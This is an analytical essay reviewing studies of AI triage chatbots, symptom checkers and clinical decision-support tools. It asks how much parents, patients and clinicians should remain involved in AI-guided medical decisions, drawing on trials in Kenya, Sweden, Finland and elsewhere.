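The argument for taking people out looks stronger for parents than for doctors. A parent may describe the symptoms wrongly, misread the advice, wait too long to act on it or give the wrong dose. Any of these errors can undermine correct guidance, so on this argument the guidance should bypass the parent, for instance by going from a sensor on the child straight to a nurse. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's objection to lay intermediaries comes close to this view, but the argument about parents combines findings from separate studies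 whose authors do not draw that conclusion.

*Real-World Use and Expert-Guided Optimization*, a study of a children's health chatbot, points out that young children often cannot describe their symptoms, so recognising an illness depends on caregivers, who are often anxious and may misinterpret warning signs. *The role of healthcare providers and caregivers in monitoring critically ill children*, a study from a hospital in southern Malawi, warns that caregivers with little medical knowledge may be slow to report convulsions or trouble breathing. Neither passage gives a rate for these errors.

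The same two studies also give reasons to keep parents involved. If a child cannot speak, the parent is the main source of information about the illness before the child reaches a clinic. The Malawi study cites work in Kenya suggesting that caregivers who learn to recognise deterioration could speed up the hospital's response, and it recommends that families and staff share the monitoring.

The argument for removing parents also depends on having something to take their place. A hospital has nurses who can watch a child and give medicine, but a family at home at night may have only a parent and a phone. Removing a parent could reduce harm in one role and increase it in another.

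### Where chatbot users lost the right answer

The Oxford experiment that Wachter and the JAMA authors disagreed about is the largest test of how laypeople use medical chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten written scenarios each, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

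The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever sources they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
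|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

With each of the three models, fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did.

In 100 average cases, the models alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. In conversation with users, they mentioned one in about 69, and users included one in only about a third of their final answers. So in about 26 cases the conversation never mentioned a relevant condition that the models alone would have named, and in at least another 34 the model mentioned one but users left it out of their final answers.

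To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. One seems to have held back details to test the model's suggestions against them.

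The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two users described the same brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In *Medical chatbots* (Lumley, 2026), the statistician Thomas Lumley explains that the advice differed because one user had stressed how suddenly the headache began and the other had not mentioned the sudden onset.

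Lumley argues that blaming the user for this isn't entirely fair. Doctors spend part of their training learning which questions to ask people who don't know what matters, and he sees no reason in principle why an algorithm couldn't learn to do the same. A doctor who heard about a severe headache and a stiff neck would ask how the headache started. On this view, many of the facts were missing because the model failed to take a history, and an AI that asked better questions could get them with the patient still involved.

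Other answers were lost later, when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A doctor would probably have ranked the suggestions and told the patient which one to worry about.

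Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than naming the condition, and the models were much worse at it. Working alone, they were right in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with about 43% for participants with or without a chatbot. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. A service that sent each model's own choice straight to the patient would have raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points but still been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

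Such a service would also need the full scenario, which doctors had written. A real patient has only symptoms and some idea of what is relevant. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, working from the same text and using everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which is better than real people did but far below what the models achieved with the text itself. Some information is therefore lost in conversation even when the simulated patient has read everything and follows instructions. The simulated patients' results also hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

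Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants relayed somebody else's symptoms. This is a reasonable objection if the question is how well sick adults describe themselves, since a person with a sudden, terrible headache may be less likely to leave out that it was sudden. But the parent of a toddler also has to relay another person's symptoms, so in that respect the experiment may resemble a parent's situation more closely than an adult patient's. However, a parent has watched the child for days and can look again, while the participants had only a few paragraphs to work from.

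The models date from 2024, and better ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to have more medical knowledge but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. More knowledge would do little for a user who never mentioned the stiff neck, but a question from the model about it would help.

### A symptom checker that did help

Laypeople can benefit from an algorithm's advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany to read a description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks set questions, and chose again. Real patients had written the 27 descriptions while deciding whether to seek care.

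Participants who saw Ada's advice improved from 53.2% correct to 64.5%, while those who saw ChatGPT's stayed about the same (54.8% to 54.2%).

Ada had solved 19 of the same 27 cases in earlier testing, or about 70%. Its users' accuracy therefore ended up roughly two thirds of the way from their unaided accuracy to Ada's. They would have done slightly better by following Ada every time, but they still did much better than they had without advice. Vaccaro and colleagues call this pattern augmentation without synergy.

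The trial removed the problem of incomplete input, which kept Bean's participants from many right answers. ChatGPT received the whole description in a standard prompt, and three people independently entered each case into Ada, with the majority result going to the participants. ChatGPT's users still did not improve, so complete input was not enough. The trial does not show whether the cause was the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice, its presentation or people's distrust of it.

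Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the two tools. The interviewees let the tool gather and analyse information, but they combined it with what they already knew and made the final decision themselves. Some complained of generic answers, and some felt overwhelmed by the information. Several doubted ChatGPT's sources, while Ada's medical database gave people more confidence. When the advice contradicted their own view, they tended to treat the symptoms as more urgent and see a doctor.

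The 64.5% is probably higher than Ada's users would reach at home, because participants in the trial only read a results screen and didn't have to answer Ada's questions. But with fixed questions, people don't have to decide what to mention, which Bean's participants found hard. A parent who would not think to report how often a baby has wet a nappy can still answer a question about it.

### When the AI misjudges the urgency

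In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance directly to the public. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

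In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system under-triaged the patient by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers had typed in complete descriptions, so no human user had distorted the facts. In one vignette, a man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without relief. The system flagged his slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

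The 52% comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), though news coverage treated it as a general rate for emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but to struggle when the danger depends on how the illness may develop over the next few hours.

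The researchers used comments from friends and relatives to test whether people could also mislead the system. Most of the comments were false reassurance, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, though some were false alarms. Where two neighbouring levels of care were both defensible, 13.3% of recommendations changed with such a comment, compared with 3.3% without one. Of the 40 changes, including the few without a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The comments had no significant effect on cases with a single right answer. A grandmother's opinion that it is "just a cold" could therefore influence the advice about a borderline case, but in this test such comments rarely made the advice dangerous. The wrong opinions that Lopez and colleagues gave to models in a clinician's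 name did more damage.

Irrelevant test results could have a larger effect than a relative's opinion. When a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case that contained only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, it showed the link in none of the 16.

#### How much depends on the answer format

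Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the way Ramaswamy's team prompted the system explained part of the result. Ramaswamy's team had required it to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more information. Fraile Navarro's team gave the same cases to six other models in four formats. The table shows under-triage on the four emergency vignettes.

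| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The errors behind the 50% were mild, even though the figure seems to confirm the earlier result. With the patient's wording, every under-triaged prose answer was only one level too low. The models had typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two of the six models also served as judges, sorting every prose answer into one of the four levels, and they classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a small sample of the answers rated most of them as safe and did not agree with the original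 study's classification of the asthma case as needing the emergency department immediately.

This makes the 52% a weaker estimate of danger, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, and their models answered again in each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette, and on those versions ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four.

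In about 60% of the prose answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to find out, such as a blood sugar reading or whether the tightness came back within four hours. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see this as a sensible first turn in a conversation, and it is close to what a nurse on a telephone line would say. But it also gives the patient more work. If the patient is a child, the parent has to take the reading, watch for the sign and remember the threshold. Advice in this form depends more on the person at home than a simple instruction to go now.

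#### Later tests

Newer models have done somewhat better, though not uniformly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, the under-triage rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These rates are lower than 52%, but the cases and scoring differ, so the difference does not measure how much the technology has improved. In a much smaller test, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to the emergency department, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one.

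The AI's stated confidence would do little to help a user decide when to doubt its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested the chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes and asked how confident they were. They under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time, as they did in 96% of all their ratings. People do take such signals into account. One of Bean's participants explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

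All of these later tests gave the AI a prepared description. They can show that the AI sometimes fails even when the user didn't cause the failure, but not how often a patient or parent would notice it.

### What parents notice

A parent's most valuable contribution may be a general sense that something is wrong. Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, asked the parents of 2,375 children to fill in a questionnaire on arrival at a Finnish emergency department, before a doctor had seen the child. The researchers later checked the medical records and counted an illness as severe if, for example, the child needed intensive care, surgery or more than 24 hours in hospital. By this broad definition, 567 of the children (24%) were severely ill.

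The table gives the sensitivity (the share of severely ill children flagged) and specificity (the share of other children not flagged) of four of the parents' answers.

| Parent's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately or very worried | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| The child is exceptionally ill | 55.7% | 67.7% |
| Something is seriously wrong | 49.4% | 72.7% |
| The child pays less attention to me than usual | 17.8% | 89.1% |

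Parents' worry did little to identify severely ill children because, although 91% of those children's parents were worried, so were most other parents. At these rates, about 516 parents of severely ill children and about 1,490 parents of children with milder illnesses were worried. A worried parent's child therefore had about a 26% chance of being severely ill, compared with 24% for all the children. A lack of worry was somewhat more informative, since it went with a risk of about 14%, but that is still far too high for a hospital to send a child home because the parent isn't worried.

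These figures describe families who had already come to hospital. Parents who were not worried mostly stayed at home. This lowers the specificity, because the study missed thousands of mildly ill children whose parents had correctly decided not to come. It probably also raises the sensitivity, because a parent who wrongly thinks a sick child is fine may not come either. A chatbot at home would have to deal with both groups, and the study has no data on them. The study also left out 45 children who needed immediate attention, and staff did not offer the questionnaire to about 6,000 families, mainly at busy times.

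Earlier direct evidence on parents' judgement was scarce. A 2019 review, *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, found only one study with original data on how accurately parental concern identifies sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That study covered 3,981 children in primary care.

#### Feeding parents' answers to an algorithm

If parents notice useful things but judge them poorly, an algorithm might use their observations better than they do. Pöyry and colleagues tested this by training several machine-learning programs on the completed questionnaires. The best one predicted hospital admission moderately well. Given one child who was later admitted and one who was not, it would rank the admitted child as sicker about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For feverish children under two, the figure was only 61%, and the uncertainty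 range included 50%.

The program relied most on the parent's opinion about whether the child needed urgent treatment, and also used parental worry and the child's general condition, so its output partly restated the parents' own judgment. Specific questions about feeding or alertness identified few of the severely ill children, and many parents left the harder questions blank. Pöyry and colleagues think a long, complicated set of questions may obscure families' useful overall impression. More structured input may therefore not always be better, even though set questions may have helped Ada's users.

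They also describe two earlier tests of tools for parents. In one, parents of 294 children with flu-like symptoms used a web program to decide whether their child needed emergency care. Its algorithm had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 13%, nearly the same as asking Finnish parents whether they were worried. In the other, 126 parents used a smartphone app that had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 74%. But that test judged the app by whether it agreed with a triage nurse, rather than by what happened to the child, so the better figures may only mean that the app and the nurse followed similar rules.

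One study suggests that sorting sick children by urgency is hard for an AI even with clinicians' notes, which normally include what the parents told the staff. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits, two at a time, and asked which child was sicker. It was right 73% of the time, and more often when the difference in urgency was larger. This task differs from predicting admission, so the result can't be compared directly with the Finnish program's.

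Hospitals can use a parent's concern without giving the parent the final decision. *Assessing the performance of paediatric early warning scores* describes a British children's hospital where staff first score measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level, along with the nurse's concern. If the score reaches three, they also record blood pressure, consciousness and the parents' concern. The parents' concern is then one input among many, which suits a signal with so many false alarms. But a parent who notices something wrong while the measurements still look normal cannot raise the score, even though that is when the parent's knowledge of the child would add most to what the monitor shows.

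### Parents as checkers

Researchers have hardly studied whether parents can recognise wrong advice from an AI. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 American caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers said accuracy and credibility mattered most. Their satisfaction afterwards was most closely associated with how useful the answer seemed, followed by how thorough it was. They often complained that answers were too long.

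The survey measured how accurate the answers seemed to caregivers, not how accurate they were. Huang and colleagues left out qualities that caregivers could not be expected to judge without medical knowledge, including how harmful an answer might be. That was sensible for a study of satisfaction, but it means the study did not show whether caregivers would spot a dangerous answer. The results do suggest a risk, because if parents respond mainly to clear, practical next steps, a wrong answer that offers them may be just as satisfying.

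Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, let 14 parents of children in intensive care question a chatbot that had access to the child's records. Each session lasted ten minutes. The study tested whether a randomised trial would be practical, so it was much too small to measure how parents handle errors.

There is no direct evidence of what parental checking could achieve, but the Finnish figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 children like those in the study, 239 of them severely ill. It wrongly tells 24 of the severely ill children to stay at home, and rightly tells 609 of the others to do so. Parents ignore this advice whenever they are at least moderately worried. If their worry is unrelated to whether the AI is wrong, they will bring in about 22 of the 24 severely ill children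 and about 502 of the 609 others.

The parents' catch rate is 91%, but their false override rate is above 80%, so by a simple count of errors they have made the AI's advice far worse. Yet an unnecessary visit is a very different error from a missed severe illness. The parents make about 23 unnecessary visits for each severely ill child they rescue. Many people would accept that exchange if the illness were meningitis, but they might not if it were a chest infection that would have brought the child in the next morning anyway. The extra visits also crowd the emergency department, which harms other patients who have to wait.

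Parents might catch fewer than 22, because a child who looks well may reassure both the parent and, through the parent's description, the AI, so that their errors coincide. But the example also understates what parents can do besides obey or ignore the advice. They can watch the child for an hour, call a nurse or tell the AI that they are still worried. An experiment could measure all this by giving parents a mixture of right and wrong advice about children's symptoms and recording what they do next, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists.

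### Measuring and giving the medicine

A parent who has described the illness well and rightly accepted the advice still has to carry it out. With a liquid medicine, that means reading the label, choosing a spoon, cup or syringe and measuring the right amount. Shonna Yin, a paediatrician at New York University, and her colleagues ran randomised experiments in which parents measured doses with different tools and labels, and errors were common. This design suits the question better than most in this field because the researchers know the correct dose exactly and can compare it with the amount each parent measured.

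These errors support the claim that parents can spoil good guidance, but they do little to support taking away a parent's say over it. If an algorithm correctly prescribes 5 millilitres and the parent pours 10, the child receives a double dose whether or not the parent could question the prescription. A more accurate algorithm would not prevent this error, and neither would an autonomous one unless the medicine no longer had to be given by the parent.

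Some treatments don't require a parent to measure each dose. A clinic can give a single injection instead of a course of syrup, a pharmacist can supply doses already measured, and an insulin pump delivers the drug itself. But for most feverish children at home, only the parent is available, so the practical aim is to make the task easier to get right. An AI could help by stating the dose in the units marked on the family's own syringe, or by asking the parent to photograph the filled syringe before giving the medicine. Experiments like those Yin's group runs could test whether this would reduce dosing errors.

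### A parent's right to decide

Besides giving information to an algorithm and medicine to a child, parents have authority over the child's treatment. In most countries, the law lets them accept or refuse ordinary treatment for a young child, though courts can overrule a refusal that would put the child in serious danger. A parent who scores poorly at recognising severe illness keeps this authority, just as an adult patient who misunderstands statistics keeps the right to refuse an operation.

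Like a patient who prefers a gentler treatment, a parent may go against an AI's advice because of values rather than by mistake. For example, a mother who lives five minutes from the hospital may refuse a night of observation because the last admission terrified her son. If she instead refused because she thought his laboured breathing was normal, she would be making a factual mistake that better information could correct.

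The appeal to values is weaker for parents than for adult patients, however, because the child bears the consequences of the parent's choice. A father who declines treatment for his daughter may be guided by his own fear of hospitals, or by what he can afford, and she cannot object. This is a reason for clinicians to review serious refusals and for the law to set limits. It does not justify letting an algorithm decide instead, because an accurate prediction of the medical risk does not determine how much it matters for a frightened child to spend the night at home.

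## Trials with real patients

In the experiments described so far, researchers scored answers that did not affect any patient's treatment. Trials in working clinics can record whether patients recovered. These trials vary widely in how much the algorithm decides, and in some it makes no decisions.

| Setting | Decision that moved to the algorithm | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care in Kenya | None | Examined, diagnosed, treated and referred every patient |
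| Insulin for type 2 diabetes, California | Each change of dose | Chose the dosing rules, measured glucose, injected |
| Blood thinners, 32 clinics in 13 countries | Working out each dose | Provided the rest of the patient's care |
| Breast screening, Sweden | Whether a mammogram needs a second reader | Read every mammogram at least once |
| Urgent care, Boston | None, though AI took a history before the visit | Watched the conversation live, then diagnosed and treated |

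### Adding advice in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The officers worked at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. When an officer with the tool finished part of a patient's record, GPT-4o reviewed it and returned a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Officers could ignore any of its advice.

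The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned them after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so the measure covers the care given as well as what happened to patients.

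Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction probably changed because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one, and the slightly higher raw failure rate with the tool is not a sign of harm.

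The tool improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, both for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan. But when Agweyu and colleagues looked at particular conditions, they found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, whether adults with high blood pressure started treatment, or whether staff recognised malnutrition in young children. Some of those comparisons involved few patients.

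The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those 716 included all 195 cases of full compliance, the other 521 were among the 805 cases in which officers departed from the advice fully or partly.

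This audit provides some of the best evidence from real care that clinicians reject good advice, and it supports the JAMA essay's account of how people use AI. However, the reviewers worked from records, while the officer had met the patient and may have known, for example, that the family could not pay for a test. The tool also commented on an officer's plan instead of making its own, so the audit does not show how patients would have done if GPT-4o had made the decisions.

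### Fewer errors without fewer treatment failures

An earlier study of almost the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), reported a much more positive main result. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 of the Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

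Both results can be true, because treatment errors are common and treatment failure is rare. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so most of the errors cannot have led to a failure within two weeks. Many of the patients had infections, and as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, many conditions seen in primary care clear up by themselves. Preventing 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits might prevent five treatment failures or none.

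Some of the improvement may also reflect better notes rather than better care. The tool asked for missing details, and by the end of the study clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490. A rater who sees no mention of a drug allergy can't tell whether the clinician forgot to ask or forgot to write down the answer. The raters also agreed only moderately on which visits contained an error. This makes the exact percentages less certain, though it would normally hide a real difference rather than create one.

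Eight days later, Korom and colleagues asked patients how they felt, and fewer than four in ten answered. With the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). A parent who wants an antibiotic for a child's cold, for example, may try another clinic if refused one. The later trial counted some return visits as treatment failures, so officers' results could have looked worse if the tool led them to prescribe fewer unnecessary drugs.

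The clinics also used the tool differently in the two studies. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the red alerts resolved barely more of the underlying problems than those who could not. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% among those without it. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives because they wanted to know how the tool performs in routine use. Their trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from it.

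Clinicians with the tool showed signs of such learning. The share of their visits where the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the other clinicians. This is the opposite of deskilling, at least over ten weeks. They may have become better clinicians, or learned what to write in a note to avoid a red signal. Rating their work again without the tool would help distinguish these explanations.

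Staff filed 12 safety reports during the earlier study, two of which concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without the tool. The software had been running in the background and had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but nobody could see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had the tool. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear on the screen.

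In both cases the software identified a danger that the clinician apparently did not act on. In three other reports, the tool had the information but failed to suggest something safer. In three more, it could not have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left too early. Twelve reports are too few to weigh these failures against each other, but they show that an algorithm's warning can fail because someone ignores it, never receives it, or never gives the algorithm the facts.

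Neither study had an AI-alone group. Clinicians examined the patients, entered the findings and made the decisions in both groups of both studies. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a warning that better processes don't necessarily help patients. The trial supports that point, but it can't show how removing the officers would have affected patient safety.

### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin need frequent dose changes, but most see a clinician only every few months. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested software on an Amazon smart speaker that made these changes. Once a day, patients reported their morning glucose reading and recent insulin use, and the speaker told them what dose to take. No clinician approved the individual changes. This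 is the trial the JAMA essay cites on chronic disease.

It had 32 participants, half of them in a comparison group whose clinicians adjusted the insulin as usual.

| Result over eight weeks | Smart speaker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose target | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Insulin taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
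| Episodes of mildly low glucose | 11 | 10 |

These differences are large for such a small trial, and the main ones are unlikely to be due to chance. The AI conducted the conversation, but dose changes followed fixed rules based on published guidelines. Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose, and clinicians later adjusted this protocol for four of the 16 patients. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the technology to let AI decide doses independently.

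The software also advised patients daily, while the clinicians it was compared with saw patients 1.3 times on average in eight weeks. A nurse who phoned every morning and applied the same rules might have done just as well. The trial is good evidence that waiting for a clinician to approve each small change can keep patients on the wrong dose, but weak evidence that clinicians choose worse doses than software when both look at the same readings on the same day.

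Glucose control matters to patients because high glucose causes damage over years, but it is only an indirect measure of that damage. The more immediate danger is too much insulin, which can lower glucose enough to make a patient collapse. Nobody in either group had severely low glucose, but with no cases among 16 patients, the true rate over eight weeks could still be as high as about one in six.

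Patients still controlled their injections, and many could have ignored the speaker. In another trial, some did override the AI. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes how adults with type 1 diabetes used two mealtime dose calculators for 12 weeks each, an ordinary one and one that learned from their past results. They accepted 94% of the ordinary calculator's doses and 79% of the learning calculator's, and their glucose control was no better with the learning version. Patients may have cancelled out its advantage by overriding it, or it may have had no advantage. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the analysis included 33 people and there was no condition in which the doses took effect automatically.

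### Computer dosing of blood thinners

Warfarin and similar drugs prevent blood clots, but the right dose varies between patients and over time. Too little lets clots form, and too much causes bleeding. Clinics therefore measure how quickly the patient's blood clots, expressed as a number called the INR, and adjust the dose to keep the INR within a target range.

*An international multicenter randomized study of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant dosage* (Poller, Keown and colleagues, 2008) compared dosing by experienced staff with dosing by two commercial programs. The trial followed 13,219 patients at 32 centres for a total of 18,617 patient-years. It is the largest trial here that gave a treatment decision to an algorithm, and it counted clinical events as well as test results.

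Patients whose doses came from a computer program spent more time in the target range at most of the centres. They also had fewer clinical events overall, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.1). Among the 3,209 patients first treated for a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs, computer dosing was associated with 37 fewer events, a fall of 24%, which implies roughly 117 events instead of 154. Chance is a less likely explanation for this difference (P = 0.001). However, these patients were a quarter of those in a trial whose overall result was uncertain, and effects found in subgroups often turn out to be smaller than they first appear.

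Even on the most cautious reading of the finding, expert staff at clinics with an established interest in this treatment did no better than a program at choosing doses. In one large group of patients, they seem to have done worse. The task suited a program well because the input is mainly a number from a blood test, the target is explicit, and the next test shows within days or weeks whether the dose was right.

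Computer-assisted dosing can still be supervised, but an earlier, smaller trial shows how that supervision can fade. *Multicenter Randomized Study of Computerized Anticoagulant Dosage* (Poller, 1998) randomly assigned 285 patients at five European centres. Relias Media's *Computers beat out staff* reports that staff stopped intervening after a few weeks and used the computer's doses. Patients given the computer's doses spent 63% of days in the target INR range, compared with 53% for patients whose doses came from staff. The trial's investigators suggested that clinics using the computer could concentrate on the few patients who are unusually hard to treat, an early version of the proposal to divide the work between computers and staff. Judging whether staff were right to intervene at the start would require examining the doses they changed.

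### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram in the intervention group a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scoring 1 to 9 were read once and those scoring 10 were read twice. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

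The trial randomised 105,934 women. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for standard screening, and its detection rate was 29% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that only one radiologist read nearly nine in ten of the mammograms.

The AI group went without a second radiologist's opinion, the value of which is known approximately. Lang (2023), an earlier report from the trial, cites a pooled analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader alone. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the group with two readers, so the software more than made up for the cancers a second radiologist would have been expected to find.

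Screening detects some cancers that would never have troubled the woman, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent harm. The number of interval cancers is a better test. These are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

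That is 82 women against 93, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%, rather than whether it is better. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result narrowly met the standard. The ASCO Post gives the absolute difference as between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Anyone who wants to remove a human check needs this kind of result, because a finding of "no significant difference" can come from a trial that was too small.

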